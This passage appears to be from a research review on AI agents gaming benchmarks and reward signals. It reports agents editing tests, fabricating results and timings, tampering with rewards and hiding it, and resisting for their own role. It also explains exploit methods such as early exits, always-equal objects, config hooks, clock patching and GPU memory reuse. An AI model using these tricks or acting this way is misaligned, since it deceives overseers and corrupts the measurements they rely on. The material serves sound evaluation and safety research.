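Some of the fall comes from repairs that also lower honest agents' scores. One OSWorld repair gives an automatic zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's virtual machine, so honest agents can't pass those tasks either. A fair test of a repair would also compare an honest agent's scores before and after it.

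On five of the other six benchmarks, code changes failed because the basic design let the agent control something the scorer depended on.

In SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected any patch that changed certain configuration files. BenchJack moved its code into an ordinary part of the project that runs when the tests import it. The code printed false passes in the right format and ended the program before a real test could fail. A longer list of forbidden files wouldn't solve this, because the tests have to import the agent's changes to test them, and any imported file can run code.

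Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, runs its tests in the agent's container, where the agent has administrator rights. A repair to the benchmark put secret random markers around the test output, and the harness accepted only the text between them. But BenchJack replaced the shell, the program that runs the test script, with one that printed false passes between the markers.

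FrontierSWE's fix deleted any score file the agent had left behind, but some test scripts crashed before the deletion step, so the false score survived. In SkillsBench, the cleanup code removed suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, so BenchJack padded its files with comments to exceed the limit.

NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, runs the agent's Python code inside the evaluator's own process. The repair limited which functions that code could call and restored the evaluator's methods after it ran. The exploit instead changed a shared library's function for comparing two networks so that it reported any two as the same.

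MLE-bench failed for a different reason. Its repaired version split the data unpredictably, but the test rows kept their original ID numbers, so an agent with internet access could look them up in the public dataset and copy the labels. Separating the agent from the grader wouldn't fix this; the designers would have to remove the identifying information.

The repair to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, moved the program that reads the test log out of the container, made the workspace read-only and cut off the network. The exploit rate fell to 23%, compared with 80% for Verified. All 171 remaining cases were in Python projects, where the agent's code still ran alongside the tests and could produce a false log, which the outside program then read correctly. These cases made up 64% of the 266 Python tasks, so the protection was much weaker for Python than the overall rate suggests.

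Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the data the grader reads comes from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. They reached this conclusion after seeing the results, and from only ten benchmarks, but it agrees with the first section's point that a new scoring formula only changes which false record scores highest.

### Do agents do this without being told to?

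BenchJack was instructed to find exploits. It read the evaluators' source code, which an agent may never see, and could retry after each failure. Its results therefore show that someone can forge these scores, but not whether anyone forged a published score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that models might struggle to construct some of the exploits in practice.

They do cite one inflated published score. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's version history and copying the official fix. If it would otherwise have failed all of those tasks, its score would have been about 61%. This is answer lookup, because the copied fixes passed genuine tests.

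Measuring how often agents falsify test results requires records of ordinary runs, such as those from NIST's own evaluations. NIST had several language models review each transcript, with access to material such as the official fix. The models rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and NIST counted the transcripts with an average rating of at least 5.

This review found that 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs showed an agent successfully looking up answers and 0.2% showed one successfully disabling checks. On a 500-task benchmark, 0.2% is one task. The reviewers also found agents adding logic that applied only to particular tests.

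Lookup was a little more common on Cybench, where agents solve security challenges by finding a hidden string called a flag. Agents succeeded by finding flags or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of logs. NIST found three instances from GPT-5, one from o3, and none from the other models, which included several from Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one instance, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution.

NIST's reviewers could have missed many cases of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested two Claude models as monitors on transcripts of known cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on tasks from SWE-bench. In one case that Claude Opus 4 missed, the agent had said its change preserved "backward compatibility". But if NIST's reviewers also missed half, the rate for disabled checks would still be only 0.4%. A better reason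 for caution is that the models NIST tested are now more than a year old.

NIST also cites cases from other evaluators. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models modify tests and scoring code. Zhong and colleagues mention that METR caught a model falsifying its timings. In a case involving models looking up answers, the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, and models' performance fell by about 15%.

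### EvilGenie: solvable problems with editable tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made cheating easy in *EvilGenie*, whereas NIST looked for it in evaluations designed for other purposes. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem.

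They first tested three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the numbers of runs on the 145 problems with sound tests:

| What the agent did | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built answers to test cases into its program | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the tests or the test script | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted the test script after passing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
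| Submitted a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 1 | 30 | 0 |

In 435 runs, only one agent, Gemini, changed the testing procedure. It edited the script after a first attempt to run it failed, and also removed the time limit. It gained nothing from this, because its program was correct under the original script. The deletions didn't help either. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini was tidying up, as its training had probably taught it to do.

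Hard-coding the answers is closer to lookup than to test editing, because the program does print the expected output. Two of Claude Code's three attempts failed the visible tests. Its third attempt and the Codex attempt passed those but failed the held-out tests.

The remaining nine problems were unfair. Most had several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. None of the agents edited the tests. With only nine problems, the rates are very uncertain, but the increase from about 1% of runs to a third is too large to be chance.

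Gabor and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same set of tools. They found no significant overall trend in hacking over time, although it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that this could mean models now hack on harder problems instead, since better models have less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that no correct program can pass

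Zhong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, altered tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict each task's description. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it. An agent that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

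The prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These figures combine four methods, which differ in how directly they falsify the result:

- editing the tests;
- special-casing, where the program recognises a particular test and returns what it expects;
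- keeping a hidden count or other state, so that the same question gets different answers at different times;
- changing how the program compares values.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of these tasks, so it edited tests on at least about 40% of them. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of their cheats.

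Of the methods these agents used, the last is the closest to BenchJack's SWE-bench exploit. In one task, the tests required the same error code to equal two different strings. Without anyone suggesting it, GPT-5 replaced the error code with an object that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. It left the test files alone, as instructed, but the tests could no longer detect a wrong value.

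It is less clear how much these rates reveal about ordinary tasks, because the agents had no honest way to pass and got up to ten chances to submit, with a report of the failed tests after each one. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a person and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So most of the OpenAI models' cheating depended on the lack of a practical way to stop.

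The prompt also affected how often cheating occurred. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strict one, although every version of the prompt prohibited changes to the tests.

Gabor and colleagues object that correcting an obviously wrong test is arguably what a user would want. I think this is fair for an agent that repairs the test and explains why, but not for one that passes the test by using an object that compares equal to everything. The objection may also explain why agents often edited tests in ImpossibleBench but hardly ever did in EvilGenie, where the bad tests were too strict but not false.

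The rates don't carry over directly to SWE-bench scores, because the real benchmark hides its tests from the agent and restores the official versions before running them. Zhong and colleagues tested both protections. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. When agents could read the tests but any edits were undone before scoring, performance on the original tasks recovered and editing tests no longer helped, but the other three cheating methods still worked.

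OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to forged test results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's audit found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed. Those tests rejected correct solutions, though Wang and colleagues say that they let incorrect solutions pass. The flaws affect at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, far more than the share of runs in which NIST caught agents cheating.

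## Research and optimization agents that report their own results

Many tasks score an agent on how fast it makes a program or how accurate a model it trains, with no pass mark. The agent's own code often produces the measurement used for the score, or runs in the same process as the code that does. The agent can then raise its score by changing the measurement without improving the program or model, much as a patch can change test results without fixing a bug.

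### A 100-fold speed-up from an unchanged program

Speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds and an agent has to make it faster:

| What the agent does | Old time recorded | New time recorded | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the program twice as fast | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| Slows the clock to a hundredth of its speed during the new run | 10 s | 0.1 s | 100 |
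| Makes the old version look slower | 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| Slows the clock to four fifths of its speed during the new run | 10 s | 8 s | 1.25 |

Only the first of these agents changed the program. In Python, code can replace the clock function used by everything else in the same process, so slowing the clock may take a single line. A scorer that rejects implausible speed-ups would catch the 100-fold speed-up but not the 1.25-fold one, which could pass for a real improvement.

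Timing a program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU) can also give a false reading. The main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so the timing code has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer. If the handover takes 10 microseconds and the calculation another 990, a timer that stops after the handover shows 10 microseconds instead of 1,000, and the program again looks 100 times faster than it is.

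METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scorer in a task to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. The program o3 wrote searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned it. It also falsified the measured time by switching off the scorer's wait for the GPU to finish.

METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which may explain part of the gap.

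METR saw o3 cheat in most runs even when it was told not to. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication on a RE-Bench task with a very high cheating rate. o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting weights much. It cheated in all ten runs under the original prompt, and clearer instructions made no difference. A warning that cheating would mean disqualification cut the number to three in ten.

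Ten runs per prompt is a small sample, and a judge model decided which runs counted as cheating, but a fall from ten cheating runs to three is unlikely to be luck. If o3 had misunderstood the task, the clearer instructions should have helped more than the warning did. Newer models may respond differently, since GPT-6 Astra stopped cheating at chess after a one-line reminder.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

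In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels and an evolutionary search keeps the fastest. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim that the system's kernels ran up to 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

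Outsiders tried and failed to verify the speed-ups. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In a number of cases, this exploit had let kernels avoid the correctness check.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes what is probably the same kind of fault. KernelBench is a set of tasks that ask a model to replace PyTorch operations with faster kernels. A kernel that does nothing can pass as follows:

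1. The scorer runs the PyTorch version and gets the correct answer, say 4, 7, 9.
2. The program frees the memory that held this answer, but the numbers stay there until something overwrites them.
3. The new kernel asks for an empty array of the same size and receives the same piece of memory.
4. The kernel computes nothing and returns the array, which still contains 4, 7, 9.
5. The scorer compares the array with the correct answer and finds a perfect match.

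A kernel that does nothing runs faster than any useful one, so a search for speed will keep it once it passes the check. To pass, the agent only has to leave the scorer's own answer in the memory where the kernel's output should be, without writing a false record. Filling that memory with junk before the kernel runs would expose the trick.

Sakana AI researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later examined KernelBench itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer system on 200 of its tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13. When they removed the tasks they considered flawed, more than 40% of the total, the average fell to 1.49. This doesn't correct the February figures, because the system and the kernels were different, but it shows how much flawed tasks can distort an average. Among 200 tasks, a single false 124-fold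 result adds about 0.6 to the average.

One kernel did reach 124. Its task ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one entry, so the correct output was 1 for every input, and the kernel filled in that constant. Its code still contained loops for the full calculation, so a reviewer skimming it could easily have missed that nothing used the loops' result.

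Another kernel ran 51 times faster than PyTorch on a multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The kernel was correct and really was faster, but only because it skipped the zeros, while the PyTorch baseline needlessly multiplied by all of them.

Both results are gaming in the sense of the first section, and neither depended on a false timing or a false answer. Lange and colleagues therefore filtered the tasks as well as checking the kernels. For example, they removed tasks whose correct outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, since a kernel that returned only zeros would never be wrong by more than 0.01. Their replacement benchmark varies the inputs and measures running time in several ways.

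Researchers who use Sakana AI's original archive of about 30,000 kernels now check the kernels first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with that archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

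### Reports that a program reads

A timing is only one of the numbers an agent might supply. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman, covers longer jobs in which the agent writes a series of files for a separate program to read. There are four kinds of job, each with six steps:

- **Data pipeline:** clean a dataset, train a model on it, and report the model's accuracy.
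- **Log forensics:** find the requests in a large log that match certain conditions, and trace the cause of a fault.
- **Performance optimization:** make a program faster and report its running times.
- **File reconstruction:** rebuild a dataset from fragments and report what changed.

Unlike ImpossibleBench, these tasks have honest solutions. The prompt tells the agent to complete the task and doesn't mention cheating or monitoring.

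In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that would check its submission and noticed that the script never loaded the model. It made up plausible accuracy figures, wrote them into the report, and submitted an empty file as the model. The submission passed all the automatic checks. The agent described its actions as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

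An agent can also fake a progress record by marking an unfinished step complete, or by inventing the intermediate file the step should have produced. Thaman calls this sequence manipulation, and it made up 31% of the exploits. Another 24% involved finding answers or other revealing information, so the exploit rates cover reading data as well as writing it.

These are the rates for some of the 13 models. The hard versions have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but offer the same opportunities to cheat:

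| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rates count all attempts to cheat, including those that failed under the final grading. All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks, where successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easy tasks. A model that never cheated on easy tasks may therefore cheat when honest work gets long enough.

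The lowest rates are less exact than they look. For example, the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data pipelines, but each model had only ten instances of each kind of job. Even if all six steps count separately, that makes 60 attempts, and a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is much too large for this to matter.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each step needs the files from the one before. Exploit rates rose sharply at a length of five, and he points out that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. This explanation is plausible, but the rise rests on few cases. Each of the 13 models ran five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five means about five of 65 chains contained an exploit, and a few chance results could have produced the jump.

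### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, which DeepSeek trained further, mainly on examples of good answers for V3 and by reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. On the same tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four types of task.

Comparing V3 with R1-Zero is better evidence than comparing unrelated models, because the two share an architecture and their original training data. But the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the whole later stage of training differed. The examples of good answers used to train V3 may have taught it habits that R1-Zero never learned.

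Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which was trained with far more reinforcement learning. The comparison within Anthropic is weaker because it treats the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, as more focused on reasoning than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, even though the newer model was also trained with reinforcement learning. Results from the two Claude 4.5 models suggest that more reinforcement learning doesn't have to mean more cheating, because other parts of training can keep cheating rare on tasks of ordinary difficulty.

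### Hardening the environment

Thaman tested four changes to the environment, one at a time and then together:

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| No changes | 6.5% |
| Random values that must carry through the agent's intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict file formats, protected scoring files | 3.8% |
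| All four | 0.8% |

The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' rates on standard tasks, so it was probably measured on a set that included some harder tasks. No single change cut the rate by half. If the four changes had worked independently of each other, together they would have reduced it to about 1.3%, and the actual rate with all four was slightly lower.

Honest work hardly suffered, as the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Success was measured by recomputing results outside the sandbox, so invented figures never counted, but copied answers could. The steady rate suggests that models that had been copying could usually do the work themselves. In one case, o3 had copied the answers from a hidden index file in two tool calls, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. After the file was removed, o3 solved the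 task properly.

The hardening therefore hardly penalized honest agents, unlike the OSWorld repair that gave some tasks an automatic zero. But Thaman didn't have an attacker search the hardened environment for new exploits, whereas BenchJack did this with its repaired benchmarks, so the 0.8% is a rate for agents that happen upon a shortcut while doing a task.

### What recomputation catches and misses

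Reviewers who read only the finished work can miss hacks. In runs where agents had permission to hack, language-model reviewers that saw only the final code and score cleared 33 of 505 confirmed hacks, or 6.5%, according to *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

The alternative is to ignore the number the agent reports and compute it again. How much this catches depends on the data. Suppose an agent trains a model that is right 74% of the time on new examples:

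| What the agent does | Accuracy it reports | Recomputed on the same test data | Recomputed on data the agent never had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and reports honestly | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Trains honestly and invents a figure | 97% | 74% | 74% |
| Trains on the test data | 97% | 97% | About 74% |

Recomputing a score on the same test data reveals whether an agent made the score up, but not whether it trained on that data, because the score is accurate for the data whether or not the agent had seen it. For this reason, outside scoring in RewardHackingAgents, Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, stopped attacks on the evaluator but not attacks in which agents read the test data.

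The test data has to move out of the agent's workspace along with the score calculation. Otherwise, an agent that can't change the evaluator can still train on the test answers.

For some tasks, a designer can't hold out any data to check the agent's result. An agent searching a log for certain requests needs the log, and there is only one correct list of those requests. When o3 copied that list from the index file, its answer matched the recomputed list exactly, and only the record of which files it had opened revealed the copying. Recomputing the list can't detect this, but a designer can record which files the agent opens or remove the ones that contain answers.

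To check a running time, the scorer has to run the program again, which exposes the timer to the agent's code again. A clock in a separate process is safer but less precise, because it also counts the time taken to start the program. If startup takes 2 seconds, a program that improves from 10 seconds to 5 appears to improve from 12 to 7, so a speed-up of 2 is measured as about 1.7. For a kernel that runs for a few microseconds, almost all of the measured time would be startup. The scorer can run the kernel a million times in a row to reduce this error, but it should change the input between runs. Otherwise, the kernel could save its first answer and return it for the rest.

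The designer also has to decide whether the agent's own figure counts toward the score. In Thaman's optimization tasks, only the grader's timings earn credit, and the agent's timings serve as a check on whether it reported truthfully. This removes the reward for one kind of tampering seen in the agents' reasoning. One agent considered changing the number of iterations to improve the reported speed-up, calling this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

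Held-out data can reveal a submission that fits only the visible cases, like the hard-coded programs that Gabor and colleagues caught with withheld tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the idea to whole tasks. Its agents improved kernels and algorithms against a stand-in score that took little compute, while the researchers withheld the real tasks. But held-out data can't fix a flawed task. The kernel that always returned the same constant would have been correct on any input of the size its task specified, including held-out inputs.

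Held-out data also becomes a less reliable measure of accuracy if the agent sees its score and can try again. Suppose 100 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are scored on the same 1,000 examples. By chance, some will score a little above 80% and some a little below, and if their errors are largely independent, the best will score about 83%. An agent that reports its best score will then overstate its accuracy by about three points, even though it has falsified nothing. The usual remedy is to reserve a second set of examples and use it only once, to score the final submission.

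## What models learn when false records are rewarded

An agent that earns reward for a false record during training will probably falsify the same record again. It may also start to falsify others, or to misbehave where there is no score. To test this, researchers have let language models earn reward by one kind of cheating and then observed them in situations outside the training.

### From flattery to editing the reward

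Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They built a sequence of tasks in which dishonesty paid, starting with mild forms:

1. The model answers political questions, and earns more if it agrees with the user's politics.
2. It comments on a user's work, and earns more by praising it even if the work is poor.
3. It works through a list of jobs, and can edit the checklist that determines its reward so that unfinished jobs appear done.
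4. It has access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the file that computes its reward.

The first two tasks reward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In the checklist task, as with the courier's log, the model writes the record that earns the points. The last task lets the model change the scorer itself. The researchers never trained the model on this task, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

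After the earlier training, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also tried to hide the edit. A control model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

Denison and colleagues then trained the model not to be sycophantic. According to DailyAI's *AI models can cheat, lie, and game the system for rewards*, this substantially reduced reward tampering but didn't eliminate it. Ordinary safety training, based on people's preferences and written principles, made no significant difference. So a developer who discovers a hackable task after training can't assume that correcting the model on that task will undo the effects elsewhere.

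Anthropic said at the time that the leading models "almost certainly do not pose a risk of reward tampering". A year later, METR reported that o3 had falsified the running times of its own code.

### Faked test results in Anthropic's 2025 study

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text, and told it how to fool the tests in coding tasks. In one version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task) described the exploits. In another, the model first trained on synthetic documents about them, such as invented articles, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that were open to these exploits:

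| Exploit | What the submitted code does | What becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Ends the testing tool with the code for success before it can record a failure | The result of the whole test run |
| Always-equal object | Returns an object that counts as equal to anything | The comparison inside a test |
| Configuration hook | Adds a file that changes "failed" to "passed" | The report on each test |

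All three make a wrong program appear to pass. The hook is the most direct forgery, and BenchJack used the same trick on SWE-bench.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's summary, which says that other bad behaviour appeared at the exact point when the model learned to hack. On unrelated evaluations, it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. It also undermined some of the work meant to oversee it. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

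Preventing the hacking also prevented these effects. Training on human feedback only partly worked, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed. The model still learned to hack, but it misbehaved far less in other situations. Prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to more misbehaviour.

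### Why permission changes the lesson

A pretrained model's training text includes many descriptions of people who cheat, and in most of them cheating goes along with other kinds of dishonesty. Rewarding a hack may therefore strengthen those other kinds of dishonesty too. If the model is told that the hack is allowed, the same action is compatible with being an obedient assistant, so rewarding it may be less likely to have this effect.

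In a simplified example, the model is a mixture of an honest character with a weight of 99% and a dishonest one with a weight of 1%. When the prompt forbids hacking, the honest character hacks in 0.1% of attempts and the dishonest one in 50%. If training follows Bayes' rule, shifting weight toward the character more likely to have produced a rewarded hack, a single hack raises the dishonest character's weight from 1% to 83%.

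Now suppose the prompt permits hacking and both characters hack half the time. A hack then gives no information about which character produced it, and the weight stays at 1%. Reinforcement learning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a ban can make things worse if the model breaks it and earns a reward anyway.

The permission also has to match the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model misbehaved whenever it saw the trigger. Training with an added prompt that mentioned the trigger, or even just "an unusual token", largely prevented this. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger had no such effect.

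A less reassuring explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when the permission is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found such a pattern in two small Qwen models that had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could edit the file that checked their answers. The models hacked in nearly every case when the training prompt included a sentence pointing to the loophole, and almost never without it.

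This is a good outcome as long as nobody sends the model a similar sentence later. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until such a trigger appears. Developers should therefore run their safety tests both with and without the permission in the prompt.

Permission also leaves the scorer as easy to fool as before, unlike decoupled approval, a training method designed to remove the incentive to tamper. It may also speed up the hacking. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of several interventions, found that permission gave only modest and highly variable protection against learning to hack, and that it reduced performance. When training Claude, Anthropic uses permission as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect, which seems a more realistic role than replacing a sound scorer.

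Good behaviour can generalise too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of reward hacking.

### Replications in open models

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at two exploits, exiting early and hard-coding the expected answers. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from simulated workplaces in which the model could harm people to protect or extend its own role.

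Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack. Models trained with permission to hack scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Models trained on a version of the tasks without the exploits didn't become more misaligned, so coding practice alone wasn't the cause.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers reflected this view, even when it was challenged. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs with neither the documents nor permission.

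Part of the difference in misalignment existed before the model learned to hack, mostly in one of the workplace scenarios. Excluding that scenario made the initial difference much smaller, but models with the documents still ended up more misaligned.

If permission works by making hacking seem acceptable, the documents should have helped. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about hacking but didn't break the link between hacking and misbehaviour that it had learned in pretraining. As a check, they wrote other documents linking reward hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The model showed more of that trait after learning to hack, so documents could create a new link even though, at this scale, they couldn't remove the one from pretraining.

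Another possible explanation is that permission works only when it is in the prompt while the model hacks. Both explanations fit the results, which come from one model and one set of tasks.

Other results with open models are mixed. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from permission. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack many kinds of coding tasks but showed almost no other misbehaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that no affordable reinforcement learning run produced high rates of hacking, so the researchers switched to training models directly on examples of exploits. Learning to hack can cause emergent misalignment, but it doesn't always do so.

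### Hacking wherever there is a grade

A model that learns to cheat on some scores can also start cheating on others without becoming dishonest in general. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable.

In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it attacked other computers to steal an answer key. The version before this training never made such attacks. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving.

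*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts Hacker-Opus with a model that, after being trained to write insecure code, also gave dangerous advice and praised Hitler. Hacker-Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would receive a grade and making the grader visible.

This result is the closest answer so far to whether a model rewarded for one false record will falsify others. It probably will if the new record also determines a score. This makes safety testing harder, because an ordinary conversation doesn't look like a graded task and may not prompt the behavior. A test for such a model needs a visible score, a way to falsify it, and ideally no honest way to get full marks.

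### Hacks that pass between agents

In coding systems that divide work among several agents, one agent's behavior can affect the others. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that had learned to fake test results could pass that behavior on to agents that hadn't learned it.

They trained small open models first on synthetic documents about testing tools, then with reinforcement learning on 1,461 contest problems. The scorer was vulnerable to the three exploits in Anthropic's study. Two of the resulting models served as sources. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used configuration hooks, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly exited early.

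Each source then supplied 3, 5 or 10 of its passing programs to a target agent as references. These programs solved, or pretended to solve, other problems than the one the target had to work on. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the weak scorer, and failed a stricter one that ran the program separately and compared its answers as text. With ten references, these were the shares of submissions that were hacks:

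| Target | Source that used hooks | Source that exited early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Hu and colleagues point out that a configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious link to the problem. Some targets may therefore have copied the hook because they trusted a teammate's code, without recognising it as a cheat. The low rates are also ambiguous, because a weaker model may not understand the trick well enough to use it.

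GPT-5.5's low hacking rate rose when it could try again. When its first attempt at a problem failed, the researchers showed it the error report and let it revise its program. It then hacked in 14.5% of these cases when given three references from the source that used hooks, and in 24.9% when given ten.

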